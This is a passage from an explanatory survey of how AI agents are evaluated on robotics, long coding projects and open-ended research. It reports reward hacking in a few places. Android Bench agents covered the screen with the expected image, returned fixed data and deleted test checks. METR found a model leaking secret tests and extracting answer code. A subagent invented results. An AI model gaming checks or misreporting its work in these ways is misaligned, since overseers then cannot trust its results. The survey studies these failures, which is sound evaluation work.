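| LIBERO-Long | 253 steps | 0.94 |
| ManiSkill-Long | 1,484 steps | 0.80 |
| BEHAVIOR-1K | 8,557 steps | 0.78 |

Detection was worse on the longer benchmarks, though these also had different tasks, and the last used a different robot that had to move around a house. Rival detectors' scores fell more. The best of them scored 0.88 on the shortest benchmark and 0.64 on the longest.

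These figures are somewhat optimistic, because Zhang and colleagues tried several limits on false alarms and reported the one that gave the best score. For BEHAVIOR-1K, that limit was 20%. If the detector's false alarm rate reached the limit, a balanced accuracy of 0.78 would mean that it caught 76% of failures and interrupted 20% of successful runs. If a robot succeeded in 90 runs out of 100, the detector would catch about eight of the ten failures and raise 18 false alarms. Roughly 70% of its alarms would then be false, and that share would be higher for a robot that failed less often.

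The score also gives full credit for an alarm at any point in a run, so it does not measure how often the warning came early enough to save a falling cup. The large video model adds a delay, which Zhang and colleagues call an obstacle for tasks that need quick reactions.

The detector also worked on physical arms. In tests with four robot controllers, it gave a random failed run a higher score than a random successful one 79% to 93% of the time, depending on the controller, where chance would give 50%. It did not always transfer from one controller to another. A detector trained on runs by π0.5 had a balanced accuracy of 0.82 on runs by ACT, a simpler controller, but one trained on ACT and tested on π0.5 had a balanced accuracy of 0.52, barely better than guessing.

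Zhang and colleagues suggest that recovery from mistakes explains the difference. In one task, the robot had to pick up a toy lion and then a banana. When ACT missed the lion, the run might fail, whereas π0.5 could take the banana and then go back for the lion. A detector trained only on ACT's runs had little chance to learn that a robot can make such a mistake and still finish, so it may have treated the start of a recovery as a failure. If so, developers would have to retrain the detector whenever a robot became better at recovering from its mistakes, or false alarms would stop the robot partway through a recovery.

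## Controlled tests of coding agents on large and growing programs

SWE-bench, the best-known test of coding agents, gives an agent a copy of a real program and a report of one bug. The agent edits the code, hidden tests check the result, and the agent never sees that copy again. People wrote almost everything the agent reads. But real programs keep growing, and an agent that adds a feature every week soon spends much of its time in code it wrote. A poor decision in the first week can then slow down or break work in every later week.

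### An early choice that makes a later change costly

In *SlopCodeBench*, Orlanski, Roy and colleagues (2026) had agents build programs from scratch and then extend them in stages. In one problem, the agents build a tool for searching source code. At the first stage, the tool only has to find exact text or simple text patterns in Python files. The second stage adds JavaScript and C++. The third adds patterns that match the code's structure, the fourth adds automatic fixes and rules that select particular parts of a program, and the fifth adds Go, Rust and Java.

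An agent might begin with one function that opens each file and searches its text. This is the shortest correct answer to the first stage, and the second stage needs little more than a longer list of file types. The design fails at the third stage, because a pattern such as `print($X)` must match whatever is inside the brackets, including more brackets. The tool therefore needs a parser for each language to work out how the code is nested.

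The agent could write the parsing code for all three languages directly into the pattern search, then do the same for the selection rules and the fixes. Each of the three features would then handle each language separately, so adding three more languages at the last stage would take nine changes. It would take three if the agent had kept all the language-specific code in one place. Both designs pass every test at the first stage, so a benchmark that ended there would score them equally.

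### How SlopCodeBench works

The benchmark has 36 problems with three to eight stages each, for 196 stages in all. The specifications describe only the program's external behavior, so the agent chooses its internal structure. The agent never sees the tests. It starts each stage in a new conversation with only the new requirements and the files from the stage before. A long conversation full of old mistakes therefore can't cause any decline from stage to stage, although the old code could still influence what the agent writes next.

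Core tests cover behavior that the specification states or shows. Other hidden tests cover less obvious cases and error handling, and regression tests repeat the tests from all earlier stages. Orlanski and colleagues count a stage as strictly solved if the program passes every test, and as solved in isolation if it passes every test when the regression tests are ignored. One unrepaired mistake at the second stage can prevent every later stage from being strictly solved.

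They also measure two kinds of decline in the code. One is verbosity, the share of lines that duplicate other code or match one of 137 patterns of wasteful writing. If 300 lines of a 1,000-line program match a pattern and 200 are duplicates, with 60 lines in both groups, verbosity is (300 + 200 − 60) / 1,000 = 0.44.

Structural erosion measures how far a program's complexity has collected in a few overgrown functions. It starts from cyclomatic complexity, which counts the independent paths through a function and rises by one with each simple yes-or-no decision. Each function gets a mass:

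mass = cyclomatic complexity × √(lines of code)

Erosion is the share of the program's total mass in functions whose complexity is above 10. For example, a program might have ten small functions, each with complexity 3 and 16 lines, and one large function with complexity 20 and 100 lines. The small functions have a mass of 12 each and the large one has 200, so erosion is 200/320, or 0.63. If the agent then adds ten decisions to the large function, which grows to complexity 30 and 144 lines, erosion rises to 0.75. If it puts them in five more small functions of the same size instead, erosion falls to 0.53.

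### What happened from stage to stage

Orlanski and colleagues ran 15 models, mostly in their makers' own scaffolds, with up to two hours per run. No model strictly solved any problem from the first stage to the last. GPT-5.5 did best, strictly solving 14.8% of stages. It solved 28.1% of stages in isolation and passed the core tests at 66.8% of stages.

The table compares the first stage of the problems with the last, averaged over the models.

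| Measure | First stage | Last stage |
|---|---|---|
| Pass rate, core tests | 64.6% | 35.5% |
| Pass rate, tests of error handling | 80.1% | 62.2% |
| Pass rate, other hidden tests of function | 62.7% | 57.7% |
| Functions with high complexity, per program | 3.6 | 23.7 |
| Complexity of the most complex function | 27.5 | 69.0 |

The average cost per stage more than doubled. Erosion rose during 77% of the runs, and verbosity rose during 75.5%. In one run, Claude Opus 4.7 wrote a 38-line main function for a program called forge. The model never moved the repeated parts into separate functions, and by the eighth stage main had 240 lines and seven times its original complexity.

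Some failures occurred at the first stage, before the agent had any old code to contend with. GPT-5.5 achieved a strict solve at one or more stages in only half of the problems, so in the other half it must have failed at least one first-stage test.

The later stages may also be harder in themselves. For example, structural search is harder than text search. SlopCodeBench never gives an agent a clean program at a late stage for comparison. When a run crashes, all its remaining stages count as unsolved, which lowers the late scores further.

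The published figures also don't show that messy code caused the failures. Erosion at one stage had almost no correlation with the pass rate at the next stage (−0.02) and only a weak correlation with that stage's cost (0.17). The number of lines of code correlated more strongly with both (−0.21 and 0.50). Erosion might do more harm over years of maintenance than over eight stages, but these results can't show that.

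Newer models have made little progress on the strict measure. Snorkel AI helped fund the benchmark and runs the leaderboard at *Software Engineering*, where GPT-6 Astra strictly solves 32 stages (16.3%), compared with 29 for GPT-5.5. Claude Opus 5.5 passes the core tests at 74% of stages, somewhat above the best result in the paper.

### Comparison with human code

Orlanski and colleagues measured 473 open-source Python repositories, at up to 30 points in the history of each, to find out whether programs written by people decline in the same way. Average verbosity was 0.19 in the human code and 0.44 in the agents' code, while average erosion was 0.34 in the human code and 0.68 in the agents' code. A repository's number of GitHub stars, a rough sign of its popularity, made little difference.

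The verbosity gap probably overstates how much worse the agents are, because the researchers based some of the 137 patterns on wasteful code that agents had written. This bias should affect the trend less, because duplication nearly doubled during the agents' runs while the share of code matching the patterns hardly changed. The erosion measure does not use the patterns, and its gap is almost as large.

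Human code declined too. Verbosity rose in 68% of the repositories with enough history to judge, not far below the agents' 75.5%, and erosion rose in 53%. The main difference was speed, as the agents' code eroded about five times faster per step and grew verbose about seven times faster. But an agent's step is a batch of new features in a small program, while a repository's step is the gap between two sampled points in a history that may cover many years. No people attempted the same problems, so it remains unclear how fast a programmer's code would decline under the same sequence of unexpected changes.

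### Asking for clean code

Orlanski and colleagues' standard instruction to the agents was only to satisfy the specification. They also tried two other prompts with GPT-5.3 Codex, GPT-5.4 and GPT-5.5. One listed bad habits to avoid, such as overgrown functions and needless checks, and the other required a plan before any code.

The code was much cleaner when the models had the list of bad habits. GPT-5.5's average erosion fell from 0.49 to 0.21 and its verbosity from 0.32 to 0.21. In most cases, quality still declined from stage to stage at about the same rate as without the list. The exception was GPT-5.4, whose code improved over the stages.

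Cleaner code did not pass more tests. GPT-5.5's strict solves fell from 14.8% of stages to 9.2% with the list and 8.2% with the plan, and the two prompts raised costs by about 12% on average. The paper lists only one run for each combination of model and prompt, so some of the drop could be chance. Still, neither prompt increased strict solves for any of the three models, which is further reason to doubt that untidy code caused their failures within these few stages.

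### The same tasks on clean code and on the agent's own

*SWE-Milestone* (Deng, Chen and colleagues, 2026) regroups the histories of seven open-source projects, in five languages, into 98 milestones, each a coherent piece of new functionality. The original developers changed an average of 27 files per milestone. The study compares two starting points for the agent, a comparison that SlopCodeBench lacks. The agent starts every milestone from the developers' code in the independent setting, and from whatever it has built so far in the continuous setting.

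Scores exceeded 80% in the independent setting. In the continuous setting, Claude Opus 4.6 scored highest, at 38%. On the machine-learning library scikit-learn, Claude Sonnet 4.6 scored 93.2% in the independent setting and 21.1% in the continuous one. The 80% and 38% figures are partial-credit scores from two settings, not pass rates measured along a chain, although Orlanski and colleagues cite them as pass rates falling from 80% to 38%. Gemini 3 Pro completely solved the largest share of milestones in the continuous setting, 13.4%.

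The score balances new features against damage to old ones:

recall = new tests passed / new tests required

precision = (new tests passed + 1) / (new tests passed + old tests broken + 1)

score = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall)

An average milestone has 17 new tests and 6,218 old ones. An agent that passes 12 of the new tests and breaks nothing scores 0.83. If it also breaks 60 old tests, fewer than 1% of them, its score falls to 0.28. One bug in a widely used function could break that many tests. If the agent doesn't fix the bug, the same tests are likely to fail again at the next milestone and lower that score too.

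Deng and colleagues found that agents kept adding new features at a nearly steady pace while damage to existing features accumulated. They traced Claude Opus 4.6's failures and found that a growing share were inherited from earlier milestones. Most of the milestones that agents solved completely came early or depended on little earlier work.

This is stronger evidence of compounding error than a curve of success against task length. The agents attempted the same milestones in both settings, and their results in the independent setting did not decline towards the end, so the later milestones were evidently not much harder by themselves. However, in the continuous setting an agent also has a longer record of its own work to keep track of, which could account for part of the gap. SlopCodeBench removes the old conversation but has no clean-code comparison, so neither experiment fully isolates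 the effect of bad code.

### Whole repositories from a description

Errors can also spread within one large job. *NL2Repo-Bench* (2025) gives an agent an empty folder and a long description of one of 104 Python libraries, then runs the real library's tests on the code the agent writes. The best system, Claude Sonnet 4.5 in the Claude Code scaffold, passed 40.2% of the tests on average. It passed 51.8% for libraries of up to 1,500 lines and 25.1% for those of 4,000 or more. No model passed every test for more than five libraries. All of these models are now at least a year old, so the kinds of failure are more useful than the scores.

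Some agents stopped too soon. Qwen3-Thinking declared the job finished within 100 turns in 49% of tasks, often without having tested its code. The paper counts every such case as early termination, although an agent could finish a small library in fewer than 100 turns.

GPT-5, by contrast, never declared the work finished in 84.5% of tasks, typically because it paused to ask whether it should continue and there was no user to answer. A one-word reply could have fixed this. Under the broader definition of failure from Pan and colleagues, stopping to ask can be good behavior, so this result partly reflects a mismatch between the model's tendency to ask and a test with no user.

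Agents also stopped keeping the parts of the program consistent with one another or with the original plan. The paper links this to limited memory, because the models with the largest context windows (the amount of text a model can take in at once) did best. But those models also differed from the others in many other ways, and Kimi K2 scored below DeepSeek-V3.2 despite supporting long contexts.

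Broken links between files were another major cause of failure. For example, an agent might write a correct function for reading dates but put it in a folder that Python doesn't recognise as part of the library. Every file that imports the function then fails, along with all the tests that depend on those files. The stronger models tended to run their code after each edit, which would reveal this kind of error at once. Some weaker models made many edits in a row without testing, which made their errors harder to trace.

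### The state of things in late 2026

Google's Android Bench shows how much newer agents can do on large programs. Its first version tested small fixes, with a median of 32 changed lines, and the best models reached a pass rate of about 90%. According to Google's Android Developers site, the second version has 30 tasks that would take an experienced developer days or weeks. Agents build parts of a food delivery app, add features to existing apps, move apps to new software libraries, or convert whole apps from other systems. Each agent attempts each task five times.

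The benchmark has two main measures. The pass rate is the share of runs with a perfect result, where all the tests pass, the screens look right and the agent has broken no rules. The completion rate gives partial credit by taking a weighted average of scores for function, old features, stated requirements and appearance, but it drops to zero if the app doesn't build or the agent cheats. A completion rate of 80% does not mean that 80% of the work is done. In one published example, a converted app scored 1.0 for function and for requirements but 0.83 for appearance, which carried two-thirds of the weight, so its completion rate was 0.89.

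The table gives the top five of the 17 models in Android Developers' *Leaderboard Archive* for 11 November 2026. The last three columns are counts from the archive's results for each task.

| Model | Pass rate (95% range) | Completion rate | Tasks passed in all five runs | In some runs | In none |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 5.5 | 40.0% (24–56) | 80.9% | 4 | 11 | 15 |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 37.3% (22–52) | 85.6% | 8 | 7 | 15 |
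| GPT-6.1 Sol | 29.3% (15–43) | 82.8% | 5 | 8 | 17 |
| GPT-6.1 Terra | 28.7% (14–43) | 81.1% | 4 | 7 | 19 |
| GPT-6 Astra | 28.0% (13–42) | 82.2% | 6 | 5 | 19 |

The ranges overlap so much that the order of the five is uncertain. Runs at the same task tend to end alike, so 150 runs on only 30 tasks provide much less information than 150 runs on separate tasks would. The two Claude models have similar pass rates, but Opus was more consistent, passing eight tasks every time compared with Sonnet's four.

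Successful runs raise the completion rates. If each successful run scores 100%, Sonnet's failed runs averaged about 68% completion and Opus's about 77%. Part of the gap between completion and passing arises because long tasks have many requirements and a run must meet all of them to pass. An agent that meets each of 20 independent requirements 95% of the time will meet them all in only 36% of runs.

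The five agents failed 505 of their 750 runs, often because of defects that a user could easily miss. The archive attributes only four of those failures to an app that wouldn't build. In NL2Repo-Bench, by contrast, many failures came from broken imports, which usually show as soon as the program runs. The two benchmarks have different tasks and models, so this difference doesn't prove that failures in general have become harder to see.

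Android Developers describes several silent failures. A news widget displayed the news but never updated it. A video kept playing in the background after the user had scrolled past it. A profile form lost what the user had typed when the phone was turned on its side. Each agent had still completed at least 86% of its task by the benchmark's measure.

More time did not always help. When GPT-5.6 Sol converted a habit tracker to Android, it reached 84% in 94 steps, then took another 121 to reach 86%. It never added the statistics screen or the dark theme. An agent in this position may still be on task but not know what is missing.

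Agents did well at translating 75 to 125 files when the same rule applied to each, so size alone was not the main difficulty. They did much worse when a new library changed how an app's parts fit together, or when the code compiled but a missing connection made the app crash later. Full conversions were also hard. Android Developers calls them unsolved, although in the November archive Claude Opus 5.5 passed one, a Bitcoin wallet, in two of five runs.

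### How tests mislead

Tests give coding agents frequent feedback, but a test can reject correct work or accept faulty work.

Some tests reject correct work because they check for requirements that aren't in the instructions. For example, the instructions might ask for a function that returns a list of overdue invoices, while the test passes only if the list is in date order, because the original programmer happened to sort it that way. An agent that returns the right invoices in another order fails. In 2026, OpenAI audited SWE-bench Verified, a subset of SWE-bench that people had already checked, and the newer SWE-bench Pro, and found faulty tests in both. These errors make agents look worse than they are. They also make a benchmark misleading when agents score near the maximum, because faulty tests may cause most of the few remaining failures.

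Google's engineers reviewed the Android tasks and tests in nine rounds, running models from several companies each time. When working code failed only because a test was too rigid, they rewrote the test. The November results suggest that two tasks may need another look. None of the top five models ever passed a task that restructures a file manager app, though all five averaged 94% or 95% on it. Three of them also never passed a task that moves the profile screen of the messaging app Signal to newer software, though they averaged about 98%. Perhaps all the models miss the same real requirement, but a faulty test would produce the same pattern, and the archive records only that the runs failed tests.

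The opposite error occurs when a test accepts work that a careful reviewer would send back. Studies that ask maintainers whether they would merge changes that passed the tests have also found this error. In Android Bench, Claude Opus 5 moved more than 200 files of the password manager Bitwarden to a new navigation library. Android Developers reports that all tests passed, but the screens stuttered because the agent had left out the closing animations. The completion rate was 95%, so another part of the scoring evidently caught a defect that the tests had missed.

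An agent can also pass tests without doing the task. Google's engineers saw agents cover the screen with a picture of the expected result, return fixed data whatever the user entered, and delete the checks inside tests. They responded by changing the data and screen sizes during testing and restoring the original test files before scoring. In older benchmarks built from public code, agents may be able to find the answer. According to Epoch AI's *SWE-bench Verified* page, its testers block network access and remove all project history from after the bug report, since that history contains the human fix.

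Rejecting correct work lowers a score and accepting faulty work raises it, so the score can be about right even when some individual changes are judged wrongly. Those wrong judgments are the larger problem for an agent at work, because it uses tests to decide what to do next. A test that wrongly fails can lead it to damage correct code, and one that wrongly passes can lead it to stop while the code is still faulty.

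### Model, scaffold or benchmark?

Android Bench separates a model's errors, such as wrong logic or a missed requirement, from cheating and from the benchmark's own errors, such as misleading instructions or a crashed emulator. It has no category for errors caused by the scaffold, so if the scaffold drops an important file from the prompt and the model guesses its contents, the run would probably count as a model error.

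The scaffold's effect varies widely. On NL2Repo-Bench, Claude Sonnet 4.5's scores in three scaffolds were within about one percentage point of each other. On SWE-Milestone, three models were each tested in two scaffolds, and each model's scores differed by about two points. The Center for AI Safety's *Evaluating AI Progress on SWE-Bench Pro* found much larger differences for small models. GPT-5.4 scored 50.5% in a plain command-line scaffold and 54.7% in OpenAI's Codex, while GPT-5.4 nano went from 37.4% to 52.1%. The small model therefore looks far weaker at fixing software in the plain scaffold, but most of the gap between the two models disappears in Codex.

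More development does not necessarily make a scaffold better. *Don't Blame the Large Language Model* (Ben Sghaier, Li and colleagues, 2026) tested 35 successive releases of the Qwen Code scaffold, all with the same model, on 50 tasks from SWE-bench Verified. It found no significant improvement in the number of tasks solved, while later releases used nearly twice as much text and nearly twice as many tool calls. Fifty tasks are too few to rule out a modest gain, and the tasks were short, whereas improvements to memory might matter only on longer ones.

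Changes to how the scaffold manages the prompt and communicates with the model were the most likely to accompany a drop in quality. In every drop that Ben Sghaier and colleagues describe in detail, the updated scaffold had passed the project's own automated tests, which checked that its code ran correctly but not whether the agent still solved problems as well as before. Users often blamed the model for declines after an update, even though a scaffold update alone could cause them.

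## Research projects by agents, graded by experts

Tests can check at least part of a coding agent's work, but only someone who knows the subject can judge whether a research paper answers its question well. Conferences rely on anonymous reviewers, whose verdicts depend partly on luck. NeurIPS, a leading machine-learning conference, has twice had two committees review the same papers, and the results suggest that a second committee would have rejected about half of the papers the conference accepted. A developer can also submit many agent-written papers and mention only the successes. The AI Scientist, an early research agent, got one of three papers into a workshop, according to *Towards end-to-end automation of AI research*.

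In *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?*, Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues (2026) tried a different method, which they call shadow evaluation. Researchers take a paper they have finished but not yet made public and write down its central question. An agent receives the question, without the paper or its findings, and writes its own paper. The original researchers then grade it as they would a conference submission. The agent can't look up the answer, and the graders have spent months on the same problem.

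### Two questions and six days

The trial, which the team published in July 2026 and revised in August, used two papers submitted to NeurIPS. One of them, the Personas paper, came from a group that included researchers at the UK AI Security Institute. Language models have fairly stable personalities, and the paper examined whether developers could measure, combine and control traits such as formality by treating them as directions in a model's weights.

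The other paper was about TabPFN, a model that makes predictions from tables of data. TabPFN gives no warning when new data differ so much from its examples that its accuracy drops. The agent had to design an alarm that detects such changes, ignores harmless ones and uses a property specific to this kind of model.

Both agents ran Claude Opus 4.8 in a scaffold called OpenClaw. Each had $3,000 of model credits, a separate computing budget, a virtual machine and web access. Each could start subagents, which are copies of the model that take on part of the work. One subagent acted as a reviewer and saw only the finished paper and a NeurIPS review form. The agents could also send drafts to three outside AI reviewing services.

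The agents had a 120-hour deadline. Both submitted drafts that their own reviewer had rated "Weak Reject", so the researchers gave them another 24 hours. The researchers also repaired a fault in OpenClaw and asked for a more readable rewrite, but gave no advice specific to either question.

The original authors rejected both papers.

| Criterion | Personas | TabPFN |
|---|---|---|
| Quality (out of 4) | 2 | 1 |
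| Clarity (out of 4) | 1 | 2 |
| Significance (out of 4) | 2 | 2 |
| Originality (out of 4) | 3 | 2 |
| Overall (out of 6) | 2 (reject) | 1 (strong reject) |
| Reviewer's confidence (out of 5) | 4 | 5 |

The TabPFN agent tested several signals from inside the model, found that none made a good alarm, and concluded that no such signal would. Viet Nguyen, who reviewed the paper, called this "proof by example". The alarm the agent recommended instead closely resembled published methods. Its AUROC, the chance that it ranks a harmful change above a harmless one, was 0.76 on artificial changes but only 0.60 on real ones. Guessing would give 0.5 in both cases.

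David Africa, who reviewed the Personas paper, objected that the agent had picked the five main traits by hand. The agent had also trained models on text typical of a trait and then measured the trait mainly by counting words typical of it, so a model could score well by learning only the vocabulary.

Both reviewers found something of interest. Nguyen confirmed from his own experience that the rejected signals don't work. Africa was struck by the finding that a model could learn the style of harmful text without starting to behave harmfully. But he suspected that the training dataset was too small to produce the harmful behavior, in which case the finding would mean little.

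### The engineering worked

Before the trial, Kirgis and colleagues asked twelve collaborators what they expected. Eleven answered a question about likely failures, and nine of them predicted that an agent would get stuck in a loop of errors it couldn't resolve. Apart from the OpenClaw fault, this didn't happen. The agents reviewed the literature, ran hundreds of experiments, collected outside reviews by email and typeset their papers. When four rented GPU machines kept crashing, the TabPFN agent traced the problem to a missing system directory and fixed it.

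The agents also caught many of their own mistakes. In five cases, a subagent invented or misreported results, and the main agent found the problem each time because it had instructions to double-check. Late in the TabPFN project, a new experiment seemed to overturn the paper's main finding, but the agent checked the statistics and found an error. The researchers found no sign that either agent had hidden or misrepresented experiments to make its paper more convincing. Both had started with more marketable claims and dropped them when the results were negative.

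### Where the projects went wrong

*AI agents can't yet do open-ended AI research*, the AI as Normal Technology essay that accompanied the paper, reports that the team spent over a hundred hours on the logs. The team describes five failures.

One problem was poor judgment of what a publishable result requires. The agents began with reasonable ideas, similar to the original authors', but tested them on small, artificial or hand-picked datasets. If a test misses a real effect half the time, an agent that drops an idea after one negative result will discard half of its good ideas. These agents tried their most ambitious ideas first, so they discarded the best ones early after weak tests and were left with the least interesting. The Personas agent had planned to spend 36 to 48 hours comparing three methods, but it stopped exploring after five hours, having seen some positive results from one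 of them.

The agents' own reviewer never recommended acceptance in about fifteen rounds, and it raised many of the objections that the human experts later made. For instance, it pointed out that failure with six hand-designed statistics did not show that every other statistic would fail. The agents added caveats and narrowed their claims instead of redesigning the experiments, partly because they gave similar weight to the serious flaws and the many trivial ones listed in the reviews. They also placed too much trust in the most lenient of the outside review services, which had recommended accepting early drafts.

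Both agents dropped their most ambitious aims within ten hours, and a third failure was that neither fundamentally changed direction afterwards. The TabPFN agent had rejected all six of its approaches within fourteen hours, and it spent most of the remaining time building a case that the task was impossible. It could have started a subagent with no memory of the failed work, but it rarely used subagents this way. The instructions may have contributed, because they required a paper and didn't allow the agent to report that it had no answer. The Personas agent did test one new method late in the project, for nine hours during the extension, but it failed. The agents recovered well from wrong numbers but badly from wrong plans, so a single recovery rate would describe them poorly.

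The Personas agent spent just over a third of its model credits and the TabPFN agent about 40%, although both could check their budgets at any time and were encouraged to use them up. One agent declared its project complete seven hours before the deadline, shortly after its reviewer had rejected the paper again. The unused time and money may be more a symptom than a cause of the poor results, since Kirgis and colleagues doubt that more of either would have made much difference.

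Finally, the agents ignored explicit instructions. Both papers ran onto a tenth page despite a nine-page limit, which would have been enough for NeurIPS to reject them without reading them. Only one agent used its paid credit for the best reviewing service. Both agents cut the exploration period short, although the rules allowed a subagent to approve this.

The researchers blame the agents' difficulty retaining important information when the scaffold condensed their long histories. The OpenClaw fault may also have contributed. Each time it occurred, the repaired scaffold restarted the session from the project files and the agent lost some context. This happened 14 times in the TabPFN run and five times in the Personas run. The researchers think the fault made little difference because the two runs failed in similar ways, but two runs are too few to rule out an effect.

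These five categories overlap. An agent that gives up on an idea too early may lack judgment, imagination or the ability to start again, and the paper's coauthors disagree about which of these explains the failures.

### Another model in another scaffold

The team repeated the TabPFN project with GPT-5.6 Sol in OpenAI's Codex scaffold to see whether OpenClaw was responsible. If the agent stopped early, the software had another copy of the model review the draft, then set the agent to work again.

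The new agent also ran experiments that were too small, contributed nothing new and handed in a draft with badly formatted figures. However, it found and used a dataset with real changes, whereas the earlier agents had relied almost entirely on artificial ones. It had the opposite budget problem, spending all $3,000 in just over two days with nearly 100 hours remaining. Most of the money went on trying out ideas, which left only a few hundred dollars for writing.

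This result makes a simple fault in OpenClaw a less likely explanation, but it is weaker evidence than the main trial because it covers one question and Kirgis and colleagues report no score from the original authors. The reversal in spending suggests that a failure profile should record what an agent did, since "poor budgeting" describes two behaviors that would need different remedies.

Earlier pilot runs, with Opus 4.8's reasoning turned off, had produced worse writing and shallower literature reviews. The team then asked Claude Fable 5, a newer model, to use the pilots' logs to improve the scaffold. Fable 5 made sweeping changes based on single examples, much as the research agents had done with their experiments.

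### How much two papers can show

Rejection alone would not show that the papers were poor, since the ICLR 2025 conference accepted only 32% of submissions to its main programme, according to *Towards end-to-end automation of AI research*. Scores of 1 and 2 out of 6 are stronger evidence, but no people attempted the same questions in six days. The original authors took much longer and used far more computing. The trial therefore shows that the agents fell short of a professional standard, but not whether researchers would have done better with the same time and computing.

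The graders knew that an AI had written the papers, and they had answers of their own. Africa commented that the agent's paper missed the point of his group's paper, though he said he would leave this out of a real review. Graders in this position might mark down a good answer because it differs from theirs, but most of the objections concern faults that anyone could check, such as a circular measure or a conclusion that goes beyond the evidence. The AI reviewers, which had no answers of their own to defend, raised many of the same points.

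The graders also coauthored the evaluation. Some of the core team are known for doubting that AI will soon automate its own development in a runaway fashion, and they acknowledge that their views could have affected the evaluation's design and the interpretation of the logs. The team recruited collaborators with other views and released the reviews so that others could judge them.

Two questions are too few to estimate how often agents fail at research. Both were also demanding machine learning questions, and an agent might do better at a modest extension of earlier work. The team tested Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.6 Sol, which newer models have since replaced. They couldn't test Anthropic's strongest model at the time, Fable 5, because the company had deliberately limited that model's abilities in advanced AI research. They announced a follow-up with more papers and with GPT-5.6 Sol, Opus 5 and Fable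 5, but do not appear to have published results from it.

### Research with an automatic score

Agents do far better when a program can score the result. *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures*, an August 2026 paper from Anthropic's Fellows Program, described agents that look for ways to train unwanted behavior out of a language model. The work covered ten kinds of behavior, including deception, sycophancy (telling users what they want to hear) and compliance with jailbreaks (prompts designed to get around a model's safety training). Each agent proposed training methods and data, and public benchmarks measured how the trained model behaved.

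The best methods greatly reduced the behavior they targeted while largely preserving the model's general abilities. They also worked on a benchmark kept out of the search, in longer test conversations, and on models up to 4.7 times larger, so they weren't just tailored to the original benchmarks. Twenty-eight experienced researchers each had up to eight hours to devise a method for the same benchmarks, and their methods did worse than the agents' best. Giving the agents human ideas to start from made no difference.

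The comparison favours the agents in some ways. It sets their highest-scoring methods against "one-shot" methods from people, who evidently had less chance to revise after seeing results. Eight hours is also a short time for research. But Kirgis and colleagues list other scored projects in which agents outdid people, including one by the company Prime Intellect to speed up the training of a small language model.

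### What the checker may explain

An agent that is scored automatically can try a method, check its score and keep whatever raises it. It doesn't need to judge which results matter, because the people who chose the benchmarks have already done so. If an idea is bad, the agent loses only one attempt. In an open-ended project, the agent has to decide whether a negative result means that the idea is wrong or that the test was too weak, and a bad decision can waste the rest of the week.

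However, the agents in the shadow evaluations had a checker too, and its verdict on both papers was correct. Recognising bad work may not be enough to guide an agent. With a score, an agent can compare any two versions of a method and tell whether a change helped. A review that lists a dozen faults and ends in the same "Weak Reject" every time gives much less direction.

It is also unclear how good the AI reviewers were, since a reviewer that rejected every paper would also have been right about these two. *Letting AI Formulate the Research Question* (2026) gives some idea of how much AI reviewers vary. Two models, Gemini 4 Argon and Muse Wonder, each reviewed five agent-written papers twice. Both scored the papers higher on correctness (averages of 4.4 and 3.8) than on novelty (3.0 and 2.2). But on one paper, Gemini recommended minor revisions, while Muse recommended rejection in one review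 and major revision in the other. No human experts took part in this test, so the agreement could reflect tendencies that the models share.

Factors other than the checker could also explain the contrast between scored and open-ended research. Anthropic's agents worked on problems that researchers had already defined, and their rivals had a single working day. The shadow agents faced new questions and a standard set by months of work. The studies also used different scaffolds. Agents may have had more practice at scored tasks, which suit reinforcement learning better.

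A cleaner experiment would give agents the same question with and without a score. The TabPFN question would suit this, since a program could test each proposed alarm on hidden real datasets.

Automatic scoring can also lead agents to cheat. In June, METR reported that GPT-5.6 Sol had cheated on some of its automatically scored tasks. In one, the model hid code in its intermediate submissions to reveal information about the secret tests. In another, it extracted source code that contained the expected answer. On the TabPFN question, however, the same model recorded its hypotheses in advance and honestly reported a negative result. This open-ended project offered less to exploit, but its instructions also differed, and METR notes that wording can affect how often models cheat.

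When no reliable score exists, the greater danger is an error that nobody notices. *Automated alignment is harder than you think* (2026) argues that research on making AI systems safe includes many tasks that are hard to define and supervise. Agents could produce convincing work on these tasks with systematic errors that both they and their human reviewers miss. The conclusions would then create false confidence, even if no agent had tried to deceive anyone. This argument is about future research programmes and is not based on observing one. The shadow evaluations are mildly reassuring because expert reviewers found the main flaws easily, but those reviewers had already spent months on the questions, and few projects have reviewers who are so well prepared.

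### Biology, chemistry and psychology

*Real science is harder than benchmarks* (Ahmed et al., 2026) reports a similar trial on scientific studies outside the core of AI research. Specialised research agents wrote full papers on questions from published work, and experts compared these papers with the originals. The experts were not the original authors, which avoids one source of bias, but the agents could have found the published answers.

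*Practical Use of Advanced AI Frameworks on Real-Life Scientific Problems* (Gulluoglu, Baby and colleagues, 2026) shares an author with that study and probably summarises the same work. None of the five systems matched the scope or depth of the original papers. Their results varied from run to run, and their reports contained invented material, gaps in their coverage of the literature and overconfident conclusions.

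Gulluoglu and colleagues gave agents three practical problems, then worked on each themselves with AI assistance. One problem was to predict which patients with inflammatory diseases would not respond to treatment. Kosmos, a system that alternates between analysing data and searching the literature, worked on this for about eight hours and produced a polished report that claimed several major discoveries.

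The experts found that it had missed two highly relevant datasets, in a field where a dataset may cover only tens of patients. It had also treated two nearly identical datasets as independent. A model trained on one and tested on the other would look more accurate than it is, because it would have practically seen the test patients before. A reader could hardly detect this error without knowing where the data came from. Claude Opus 4.8 and ChatGPT-5.5 both suggested suitable datasets but never downloaded them, and Claude clearly said so.

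The experts then combined the data into one table and tried again with Kosmos and Claude. When tested on patients from a different study, Kosmos's predictions had an average AUROC of 0.51 and Claude's about 0.45, so neither did better than guessing. The human-led models reached only 0.61 to 0.63, so the problem was evidently hard even after the data had been found.

In another problem, agents had to test software that reads drawings of molecules in scientific papers. They often got the right structure by finding the compound's name in the text and looking it up online. A program that checked only the answer would give this full marks. On the last problem, predicting the properties of possible drugs, one agent matched the human expert. That problem came with prepared datasets and measured values to predict, so it was the most like the scored tasks in machine learning. But a single success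 is weak evidence, and the graders were again comparing agents with their own work.

Agents can also carry out studies with human participants. *Closing the Empirical Loop* describes a system of agents that developed three psychology studies, did the analysis and wrote a full manuscript for each. People launched and monitored the experiments and chose the final versions of the figures. Expert reviewers then assessed the manuscripts.

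Mitchener, Yiu and colleagues (2025), in *Kosmos*, graded the system's reports in more detail by having independent scientists check 102 statements one at a time. The scientists judged 79.4% of the statements accurate overall, but the rate was 85.5% for statements based on data analysis, 82.1% for statements about the literature and 57.9% for syntheses, which combine findings into an interpretation. The figure for syntheses is imprecise because they made up only about a fifth of the statements.

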